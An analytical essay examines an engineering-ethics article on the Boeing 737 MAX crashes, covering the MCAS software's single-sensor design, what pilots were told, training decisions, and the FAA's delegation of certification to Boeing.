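# Herkert, Borenstein and Miller on the Boeing 737 MAX: what the crashes teach about automation and engineering responsibility

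## The article and the software that failed

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017 and crashed twice in its first two years, killing 346 people. Both times, new flight-control software forced the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Herkert, Borenstein and Miller examined the crashes as a case in engineering ethics in *The Boeing 737 MAX*, published in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* in July 2020, while regulators still barred the aircraft from flying. Joseph Herkert is a scholar of science, technology and society at North Carolina State University, Jason Borenstein is an ethicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Keith Miller is a computer scientist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. In earlier work on self-driving cars, the three had argued that engineers should weigh the ethics of the whole transport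 system, not only of the individual vehicle.

Herkert, Borenstein and Miller based their account of the 737 MAX on government reports and news stories. They argue that engineers must put public safety first and that the decisions about this software did not. They propose a stronger voice for engineers inside large organizations, more active professional societies, and teaching that fosters moral courage, the willingness to act on one's convictions under pressure.

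### Larger engines on an old airframe

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, an update of its A320 with larger, more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing dropped its plan to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft and in August 2011 announced the MAX, an update of the 737 NG ("Next Generation") with engines similar to the A320neo's. The MAX sold well. Herkert and his co-authors count 5,000 orders from more than 100 airlines.

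The engineering was harder. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the difficulty to 1967. Passengers then often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so Boeing built the 737 low to the ground. The engines of the 737 NG had 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with 29 for Boeing's 757, and a bigger engine would not fit in the same place. Boeing mounted the MAX's bigger engines higher and farther forward.

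That changed how the aircraft pitched at a high angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Test pilots noticed the effect in a steep, fast turn, when the control column went slack where the rules required steady resistance. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

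### The two flights

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later with 189 people on board. Throughout the flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the flight recorder, the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds after the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots trimmed back, using thumb switches to adjust the stabilizer so they wouldn't have to keep pulling on the column. About five seconds after they finished, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and more than 20 further nose-down movements followed in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few.

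Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. (The article prints March 20, which cannot be right because it also dates the American grounding to March 13.) The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The stabilizer then moved nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switches, the stabilizer moved nose-down again. The crew then cut electric power to the stabilizer while the nose was still trimmed down. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs, a sign that the power was back on. Five seconds later, the stabilizer moved nose-down once more and the aircraft pitched toward the ground.

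### How MCAS worked

MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up, and the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. In a real high-angle maneuver, the pilot had to pull harder on the column to hold the same attitude, which restored the control force that the rules require. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

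The 737 has one AOA sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, only one of which runs MCAS on a given flight. Each computer took its reading only from the sensor on its own side, so a single bad sensor could set off the whole sequence, which made it a single point of failure. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020), the system recognizes broken circuits but labels wrong values from a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor as valid. The Lion Air sensor had been miscalibrated during a repair, and nobody had noticed. Boeing had intended a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors to be standard, but the delivered software activated it only for airlines that bought an optional display, which neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian had done.

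MCAS repeated its commands because of how it reset. Pilots could stop or reverse it at any time with the thumb switches. When they let go, the system reset, waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, issued a new command. Boeing's engineers had assumed that a pilot would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral, so each new command would start from the same position. But a touch of any length triggered the reset, and each new command moved the stabilizer by a set amount wherever it already was.

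The size of one command is easy to check. The FAA gives a rate of 0.27 degrees a second and a maximum of 2.5 degrees per activation. The rate also appears in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the limit in the House report. A full command therefore lasts

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds,

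which agrees well with the 10 seconds recorded on the Lion Air flight and the nine on the Ethiopian one.

Suppose a pilot responds to the first command with a one-second tap on the switch, which corrects almost nothing. Five seconds later, MCAS starts again. About 25 seconds after the first movement began, the stabilizer has moved nearly 5 degrees nose-down. Its full range is about 17 degrees, but only 4.2 degrees are on the nose-down side of zero. An aircraft that started at zero would therefore reach the mechanical stop before the second command was complete, though one trimmed further nose-up would have more room. AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* calls a single 2.5-degree movement about half of the stabilizer's total travel, which is roughly true only of the nose-down part.

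Partial corrections only delay the result. If a pilot reverses half of each MCAS command, the stabilizer still moves a net 1.25 degrees per cycle and reaches 5 degrees after four cycles. With the flaps up, the thumb switches also move the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so reversing a command took longer than the command itself. Indonesian investigators, whose findings AirInsight reproduces, also concluded that repeated activations without adequate trim would move the stabilizer to its maximum deflection. The control column is of little help by then, because it moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the stabilizer's rear edge, and a stabilizer far enough out of position overpowers them.

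### How a small function became a large one

MCAS as Boeing first designed it could not have done this so quickly. It was meant for fast, steep turns and activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force, the load that a hard turn puts on the aircraft, were both high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, which would take a little over two seconds at the later version's rate.

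In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case too. A control surface has less effect in slow air, so Boeing raised MCAS's limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. An aircraft slowing toward a stall pulls no unusual g-force, so Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, which had been the only independent check on the AOA reading. The program's leaders approved the change on March 30, 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing what could happen when software written for one situation was adapted to another.

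Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on its KC-46 tanker, a military derivative of the 767. The House investigators found that the tanker's version takes data from at least two AOA sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, has limited power to push the nose down, and disengages when the pilot pulls back on the stick. The MAX had none of these protections. This is probably the best evidence that the single-sensor design was a choice rather than the result of limited engineering knowledge at the time.

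### The charge of masking

Herkert and colleagues hold that the central ethical issue is arguably Boeing's use of software to "mask" a questionable hardware design, the repositioned engines. They draw on Gregory Travis, a software developer and pilot who made this argument in 2019, and add that Boeing compounded the error by giving a failure-prone sensor no backup and by not telling pilots about the software. They concede that such software fixes are common, but object that safety then depends on fixes that may not be able to ensure it.

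Herkert, Borenstein and Miller's main precedent for the 737 MAX is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically blocked a dangerous dose, but the manufacturer replaced them with software controls in the Therac-25. The manual contained too little information about how the software might malfunction, and operators did not know what to do when certain errors appeared. Six patients received massive overdoses; some died and others were seriously injured.

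The parallel is imperfect, because the Therac-25's software had bugs, whereas MCAS did what its designers had specified. In another respect it is closer than the article suggests, because both newer models relied on software where the older ones had used a physical safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back operates a cutout switch that stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing designed it to inhibit that switch whenever it was active.

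The article's other comparison is weaker. In 2013 a jury held Toyota responsible in a case of unintended acceleration after expert witnesses cited bugs in the electronic throttle's software and defects in its fail-safes. The case shows that embedded software can be dangerous, but it isn't an example of what Boeing is accused of, which is using software to compensate for a questionable change in hardware.

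### What MCAS was for

The charge also depends on what MCAS was meant to correct. The article describes MCAS as stall prevention and refers to a decision to "mask the jet's subsequent dynamic instability". Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, disputed this, saying that MCAS was not an anti-stall system and existed to give pilots the handling qualities they prefer. The FAA similarly says that without MCAS the control column would feel lighter than the regulations allow in some small parts of the flight envelope, such as the approach to a stall. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) also classes MCAS as part of a system that enhances pitch handling.

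Boeing's own documents do not fit that description well. The presentation that won approval for the 2016 expansion was titled "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation", and the NTSB says the change was meant to improve stall characteristics and identification at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review left open whether MCAS counts as a stall identification or stall protection system, since that depends on how the aircraft behaves near a stall without it.

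After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA tested how the 737 MAX flies without MCAS. They found that its basic stall characteristics comply with the rules with or without the system. Agency directors at the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, also indicated in interviews that the aircraft would have acceptable stability without it. Both agencies had approved the MAX and so had some interest in the answer, but the flight tests are more direct evidence than anything available to Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, who inferred instability from press accounts. The FAA still maintains that the aircraft would break the rules on control feel without MCAS, and that Boeing may not remove it unless it supplies something comparable. This is consistent with the test results, because an aircraft can be stable and stall acceptably even if its control column feels too light.

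If the regulators are right, MCAS was correcting how the aircraft felt to pilots in a region that airline flights seldom enter. The most alarming premise of the masking charge, that the software hid an airframe unsafe to fly, would then be false. Such a correction is not improper in itself; the 737 NG also has software that moves the stabilizer to give pilots the right feel. The complaint about redundancy still stands, and it would be hard to answer whatever MCAS's purpose was.

 

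MCAS was meant to make the control column heavier in rare maneuvers, but one false sensor reading could leave the pilots without the strength to control the aircraft. If the MAX could fly safely without MCAS, designing the system to switch off at the first sign of a bad reading would have had very little downside.

### The redesign

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made new flight control software mandatory for the 737 MAX that November. The repair kept MCAS and did not move the engines.

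The computers now compare both angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS does not act if the two differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the accident flights, they differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. MCAS can activate only once for each high-angle event, and only after the reading rises past the threshold. The thumb switches now pause the system instead of resetting it, and any stabilizer movement it commands afterward counts toward the same maximum of 2.5 degrees. A separate limit disables MCAS before the stabilizer reaches a position that the pilots could not counter with the column alone. The alert for disagreeing sensors now works on every aircraft.

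Herkert and colleagues had correctly described the main changes some months earlier: the software would use two sensors, activate only once and have less power. They left out another change, a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops erroneous stabilizer commands from either. Boeing and the FAA added it after their wider review found an unlikely computer failure that would have required a quick response from the crew.

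Two sensors can show that the readings disagree but not which one is wrong, and EASA said in 2019 that it would prefer three. With two, the software's only safe response is to stop using MCAS while the readings conflict. This is acceptable only if pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, so the redesign relies on the same test results that cast doubt on what the article says about instability.

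## What pilots knew and how far they could trust the automation

Airlines flew the 737 MAX for almost 18 months before Boeing told their pilots that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, hours after the program's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

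Herkert, Borenstein and Miller date the disclosure of MCAS to a Boeing bulletin of November 6, 2018, and an FAA directive of the following day. That is a few days too early, because neither document named MCAS. In the bulletin, Boeing described the symptoms, including the repeated nose-down movements. It told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the motor moves the stabilizer without a command. Boeing first described MCAS on November 10, in a message to airlines, many of which had asked for more information.

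The FAA had named MCAS in a draft of its directive and then deleted the name. Stephen Dickson, who later became the agency's administrator, explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the name out of a checklist, which pilots must act on within seconds, but a poor one for leaving it out of a manual, which they read on the ground. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots with an inadequate mental model of MCAS and should have required training.

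### The alert that did not work

The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the alert's software in July 2015. It found the fault in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. According to the House committee, Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with an inoperative alert. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

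The FAA held that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to supply it once it was part of the approved design. The alert would not have stopped MCAS or shown the pilots what was moving the stabilizer. It might have helped most on the ground. A mechanic had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash, and the crew of the next flight reported that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An angle-of-attack alert would have pointed maintenance staff toward the newly installed sensor.

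### Why Boeing wanted no simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots qualified on the older 737 NG to be able to move to the MAX without a simulator session. The FAA grades the "differences training" for such a move from Level A, which can consist of printed material, to Level E. Boeing aimed for Level B, which a pilot can complete on a computer. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that this was a "design objective" of the program.

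Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause was worth between $200 million and $391 million. Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would need no simulator course, but the FAA did not decide the matter until August 2016. It then provisionally approved Level B training, which it estimated a pilot could finish in about two hours.

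This goal affected the aircraft as well as the training. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed display, which pilots could have compared with the measured airspeed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and the risk of a simulator requirement. The same year, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasizing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

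Requiring simulator training would not by itself have prepared pilots for MCAS, because a syllabus written from the published manual would have left it out. But Boeing's commercial reasons for avoiding simulator training also gave it reason not to draw attention to the software, and after the first crash it still defended leaving MCAS out of the manual. In January 2019 it proposed only Level A training on MCAS. On March 1, nine days before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA warned that the planned software changes might require more than Level A training.

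### Trust calibration

Herkert and colleagues connect this silence to trust calibration, which means matching how much a person relies on an automated system to how reliable it is. Pilots who trust automation too little may add risk by intervening, while those who trust it too much may notice a problem too late to act. Training and clear documentation help pilots manage the hand-off between themselves and the machine. MAX pilots lacked both, and many did not know that MCAS existed.

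The last point can be taken further than Herkert, Borenstein and Miller take it. The Lion Air crew could not have trusted MCAS too much or too little, because they had never heard of it. The question of how much to trust the automation fits the Ethiopian flight better, because Boeing and the FAA had by then described the symptoms. That crew needed to know when to switch the automation off. The cutout switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so the pilots must then turn a trim wheel by hand. It is best to use the switches after trimming the aircraft back to neutral, but the Ethiopian crew used them while the nose was still trimmed down.

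On trust calibration, Herkert, Borenstein and Miller cite two studies that Borenstein wrote with other colleagues. The first, from 2018, was a preliminary survey of parents about overtrust in health-care robots for children. The second, from 2020, compared the views of clinicians and parents on pediatric exoskeletons, powered frames that a child wears to support movement. Both examined attitudes toward devices that the respondents knew about. They support the general idea that people may rely on a machine more than they should, but they are weak evidence about pilots, who train for years on their equipment and in this case had to react within seconds to software that no one had described to them.

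Misplaced trust is easier to find at Boeing. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not have a single point of failure because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", which made the pilot the backup. A union official answered that the Lion Air crew had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

### The pilot Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment relied on four assumptions about this backup, which the NTSB set out in its 2019 report:

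- Pilots would readily recognize a movement that they had not commanded and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures that they had memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Based on them, it classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing used "major" for events of remote probability that might reduce control or redundancy or increase the crew's workload.

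The hazard grade determined how much protection the design needed, and "major" was too low to require a second sensor. The reasoning was partly circular. Boeing relied on prompt pilot reactions to justify the lower grade, which then let it omit protection that would have made those prompt reactions less important.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess their response to the movement whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a false sensor reading. The test therefore left out the other effects of a false reading. On the real flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off around takeoff, before MCAS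 moved the stabilizer. The crews also received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

After Boeing expanded MCAS in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator and left its rating unchanged. Boeing did not repeat its analyses of single and multiple failures. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

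### What three crews and one test pilot did

Three crews met the fault in flight, and their experiences were the best test of the assumptions. On October 28, 2018, the day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down commands with the thumb switches before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the trim system with the cutout switches, but the problem came back almost at once when he restored it. He cut the power again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

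This flight shows that a crew could save the aircraft without knowing about MCAS, but these pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. They recognized the problem only after several MCAS commands, and the House committee credits a third pilot riding in the cockpit with seeing what was happening and telling them what to do. The captain's log entry omitted the stick shaker and the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy and relied on the thumb switches. The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, but not after the first command. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

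According to the House committee, a Boeing engineer sent an email in November 2012 about a simulator exercise in which the stabilizer ran away during a steep turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognized the fault and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard grade, on the assumption that not every pilot would react quickly enough. Boeing recorded the slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA.

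The committee compares the 10 seconds with FAA guidance that pilots will recognize and respond to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because according to the email the pilot took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch, and he may have noticed the problem or pulled on the column sooner. The exercise also involved only two pilots, in a steep turn rather than a climb after takeoff, so it cannot show how often airline crews would be too slow. Still, Boeing had seen a professional test pilot miss the expected time by a wide margin, without the alerts that a false sensor reading would have added.

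The difference in time would have mattered on the MAX that Boeing delivered, because MCAS moved the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and completed a full command in 10. Little evidence supports the four-second figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer. In a 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota, Michael Gillen concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event, which is long enough for two full MCAS commands.

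### Airmanship or design

William Langewiesche, a journalist and pilot, made the best-known case against the crews in *The New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. Herkert and colleagues report that he accepted that Boeing had made serious mistakes but called the crashes "a textbook failure of airmanship". In his view, the pilots failed to identify a variant of a simple runaway trim in broad daylight and flew too fast at low altitude without throttling back. He blamed cost-cutting airlines and lax regulators for putting inexperienced pilots in the cockpit.

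Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied in a letter to the editor. He agreed that poor training and inexperience are problems worldwide, but held that they did not excuse a design he called a "death trap". He had flown both accident sequences in a MAX simulator. Unlike a classic runaway stabilizer, he wrote, they began with confusing airspeed and altitude problems that masked MCAS. Flight recorder data support this account. MCAS also moved the stabilizer in separate bursts, whereas Boeing had expected pilots to recognize a continuous movement.

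The claim that the pilots were inexperienced fits some of them better than others. According to the House committee, both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, though only 103 of those were on the MAX, and his first officer had 207 hours on 737s. Hours are a crude measure of skill, and Lion Air had a poor safety record; the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. But experienced American pilots praised Ethiopian Airlines' training program.

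Langewiesche's account of what the Ethiopian crew did is better supported. The FAA's directive told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight, and the flight recorder indicates that the power came back on. Herkert and colleagues, however, cite a preliminary report that the pilots followed Boeing's checklist, and an interim report of March 2020 that cleared them and blamed the design.

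Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022, after the article appeared, and again attributed the crash to MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopians had largely neglected the crew's performance. The Americans argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French said that the crew used the electric trim too little and the captain did not reduce thrust, which together made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. All three countries had some interest in the findings, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline, Boeing is an American manufacturer, and a French company helped build the engines.

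These comments make it hard to defend the interim report's position that the crew's actions played no part. But they do not show that the pilots, rather than MCAS, were the deciding factor, as Langewiesche concluded. In December 2018 the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unrepaired. Even assuming that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Better airmanship could have saved either flight, but when a design relies on nearly every crew responding correctly, some crew will eventually make a mistake.

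### Training since the crashes

Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. That November, the FAA required every MAX pilot to complete a session in a full flight simulator. In the session, pilots experience an MCAS activation, use the hand wheel to deal with a runaway stabilizer, and practice a takeoff in which a false angle-of-attack reading makes the airspeed readings unreliable.

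In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations that went beyond the MAX. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers reassess every American airliner on which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and take all the likely alerts into account. It also asked for validated ways to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX* that the recommendations covered more than the MAX because the process that had approved MCAS was still in use for other aircraft. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash repeated all seven recommendations.

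The redesign made the MAX less dependent on pilots' quick reactions, but cockpit alerts have improved less. Most modern airliners have a central system that displays faults and helps crews rank them. The FAA had excused the MAX from having one after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. In December 2020 Congress passed a law barring the FAA, after two years, from certifying any more airliners without such a system. In December 2022 it exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on the condition that Boeing equip the MAX fleet with an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

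## How the FAA came to rely on Boeing's own safety work

Boeing wrote the safety analysis that brought its assumptions about pilots into the approved design. By the end of the program, the FAA had also let Boeing approve that analysis. Herkert and colleagues call the agency's growing reliance on self-regulation "ill-advised" and say that production pressure and a "cozy relationship" between the FAA and Boeing made the problem worse.

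### How an airliner gets its certificate

The FAA approves an airliner's design with a type certificate, then each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. For the MAX, Boeing sought an amended type certificate, which treats the aircraft as a variant of the 737 that the FAA first certified in 1967.

The manufacturer does most of the engineering work. It tests the aircraft and writes a safety assessment of each important system, covering how it could fail, how serious the result would be, and how likely it is. Then either an FAA engineer or, under delegation, an authorized representative (a Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf) must confirm that the work meets the rules. The last steps are short. For the newest MAX, they were a board meeting, a statement from Boeing that the project was complete, and signatures, according to Ostrower in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting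 to clear 737 Max 10*.

How much the FAA sees depends on which documents it keeps for its own review. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) reports that once the agency handed approval of MCAS to Boeing, the company no longer had to share details of the system with the two FAA engineers who had been following it.

### The 96 percent figure

Herkert, Borenstein and Miller write that the FAA relied more on manufacturers from 2005 and that by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96 percent of its own work. Kitroeff and colleagues give the same date and percentage, but they also show that the FAA had already used engineers inside Boeing for decades. The FAA originally chose these engineers itself. After heavy industry lobbying of Congress, new rules let manufacturers choose them, subject to an FAA veto.

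The representatives also lost much of their direct contact with the FAA, and Boeing managers decided what to present to the agency. A May 2019 *Seattle Times* story, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, reports that in 2016 a representative insisted on stricter tests of the fire-suppression system around the MAX's engines. His fellow certification engineers backed him, and less than a month later Boeing removed him from the program.

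The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from one unnamed agency official, with no account of what was counted. Delegating 96 percent of the work could be sensible if the FAA kept the most dangerous 4 percent, but MCAS was in the part it delegated. The agency objects to the word "self-certify". Aerospace Testing International quotes its statement that it "never allowed companies to police themselves", and the FAA says its staff spent 110,000 hours on the MAX and flew or supported 297 test flights.

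### Three flaws in the MCAS analysis

Herkert, Borenstein and Miller list three flaws in Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, taken from a story that Dominic Gates published in *The Seattle Times* a week after the second crash. Gates had asked Boeing and the FAA to respond to the details before that crash. Boeing replied that there were "some significant mischaracterizations" but did not identify them.

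The analysis understated the power of MCAS because it still gave the original limit of 0.6 degrees per activation, not the later 2.5. Foreign regulators received the same document. FAA engineers told Gates that they learned of the higher number only when Boeing described MCAS to airlines after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's safety analysis also ignored that MCAS could activate repeatedly, so correcting the limit it gave for a single activation would not have been enough. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, said that because MCAS reset after each use, it "effectively has unlimited authority".

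The third flaw was the hazard grade. Herkert, Borenstein and Miller say that Boeing rated the risk too low, which permitted the single sensor. That is true for normal flight, where Boeing graded a failure "major" and its probability had to be below one in 100,000. But the single sensor was hard to defend even by Boeing's own grades. Gates reports that Boeing graded the same failure "hazardous" in a banked, descending spiral. Meeting that grade's limit of one in 10 million typically requires at least two separate inputs.

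Boeing could have argued that such spirals are rare. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft spends no more than one hour in 100 in the maneuver, the chance of both together is

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000,

which just reaches the limit. This reasoning would not cover a false reading in an ordinary climb, which is what both crews had. That failure could destroy the aircraft, which makes it "catastrophic", and the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours.

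### How the larger MCAS got past the FAA

Boeing's early review described a system that would activate only in rare, sharp turns at high speed, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. Midway through the program, the two engineers responsible for flight controls left the FAA's Boeing office. They had 50 years' experience between them and, according to Kitroeff and colleagues, had come to see the job as mostly paperwork. The FAA replaced them with an engineer who had little background in flight controls and a new hire three years out of a master's program.

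In 2016 FAA managers let Boeing approve a batch of safety assessments they considered low risk, including the one for MCAS. Boeing was making MCAS more powerful at the time. Its engineers assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and that a malfunction would be less dangerous at low speed. They concluded that the risk had not grown, and Boeing sent the FAA no new assessment.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing had to update its safety analysis. Kitroeff and her colleagues say the rules did not require a new review. A former FAA engineer and a former Boeing representative told Gates that companies must update these analyses after flight tests, although the FAA and the company sometimes agreed to do so later.

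Herkert, Borenstein and Miller overstate the case when they write that Boeing increased MCAS's power without notifying the FAA. An FAA test pilot learned the details in several briefings in 2016. But his job was to judge how the aircraft flew, and the engineers who judged system safety did not know about the increase. Boeing's claim that the FAA "considered the final configuration" of MCAS may be literally true because the pilot was briefed.

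Under delegation, the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA should have given the agency another source of information. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, and did not tell the FAA.

### The estimate of fifteen more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers searched their files and found that their safety review of MCAS did not mention that the system could push the nose down hard and repeatedly. Officials still decided against grounding the aircraft. In December 2018, the agency estimated that there would be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's expected life of 45 years if nobody fixed MCAS.

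The FAA makes such estimates using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, the method multiplies the number of times the fault is likely to occur by the share of cases in which the crew fails to control it. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail, so fifteen crashes would correspond to about 1,500 false activations over 45 years, or about 33 a year.

These numbers help explain why the MAX kept flying. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years. Over the five months between the two accidents, that average rate gives

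15/45 × 5/12 ≈ 0.14 crashes,

and the true figure for the small fleet of 2018 would have been lower still. Boeing was already working on new software, so a short wait could look tolerable to someone who trusted the estimate.

But the result depended heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If one in 10 failed, the same calculation would predict 150 crashes. By December 2018, two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed. Those two cases did not support a success rate of 99 percent, though the sample was tiny and neither crew had received the FAA's warning.

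The FAA did not publish the estimate, which became public only at congressional hearings in December 2019. Airlines and pilots had no chance to judge the risk for themselves. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and cited similarities between the two flight paths.

### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Herkert and colleagues write about conflicts of interest without using the term, but the House committee calls the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture".

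A regulator can fail in the same way without being captured, because it lacks staff or expertise or because the company doesn't tell it what it needs to know. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* lists three conditions that make delegation risky: a company with reasons to withhold information, an agency without the resources to monitor complex work, and political influence. All three can be present at once. One way to distinguish capture from the other causes is to ask what officials knew. The evidence for capture is stronger if they understood a hazard and still sided with the company against their own experts than if they never learned of it.

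MCAS is a poor example by that test. The engineers who should have assessed it had an outdated number and little experience, and the managers who delegated it thought it was minor.

The dispute over the MAX's rudder cables supports the charge better. FAA engineers feared that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cables that control the rudder, and suggested adding a second set or a computerized system. Most of the people working on the problem insisted on a change. In July 2015 the head of the FAA's Seattle operation, Jeff Duven, sided with Boeing. According to Kitroeff and colleagues, managers conceded in writing that the aircraft "does not meet" the agency's guidelines on protecting flight controls, but called a fix "impractical at this late point in the program". Duven also cited the aircraft's safety record, so he had an engineering argument for the decision. An FAA panel still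 concluded in 2017 that siding with Boeing had created "an environment of mistrust". By then, managers had let Boeing approve the cables itself.

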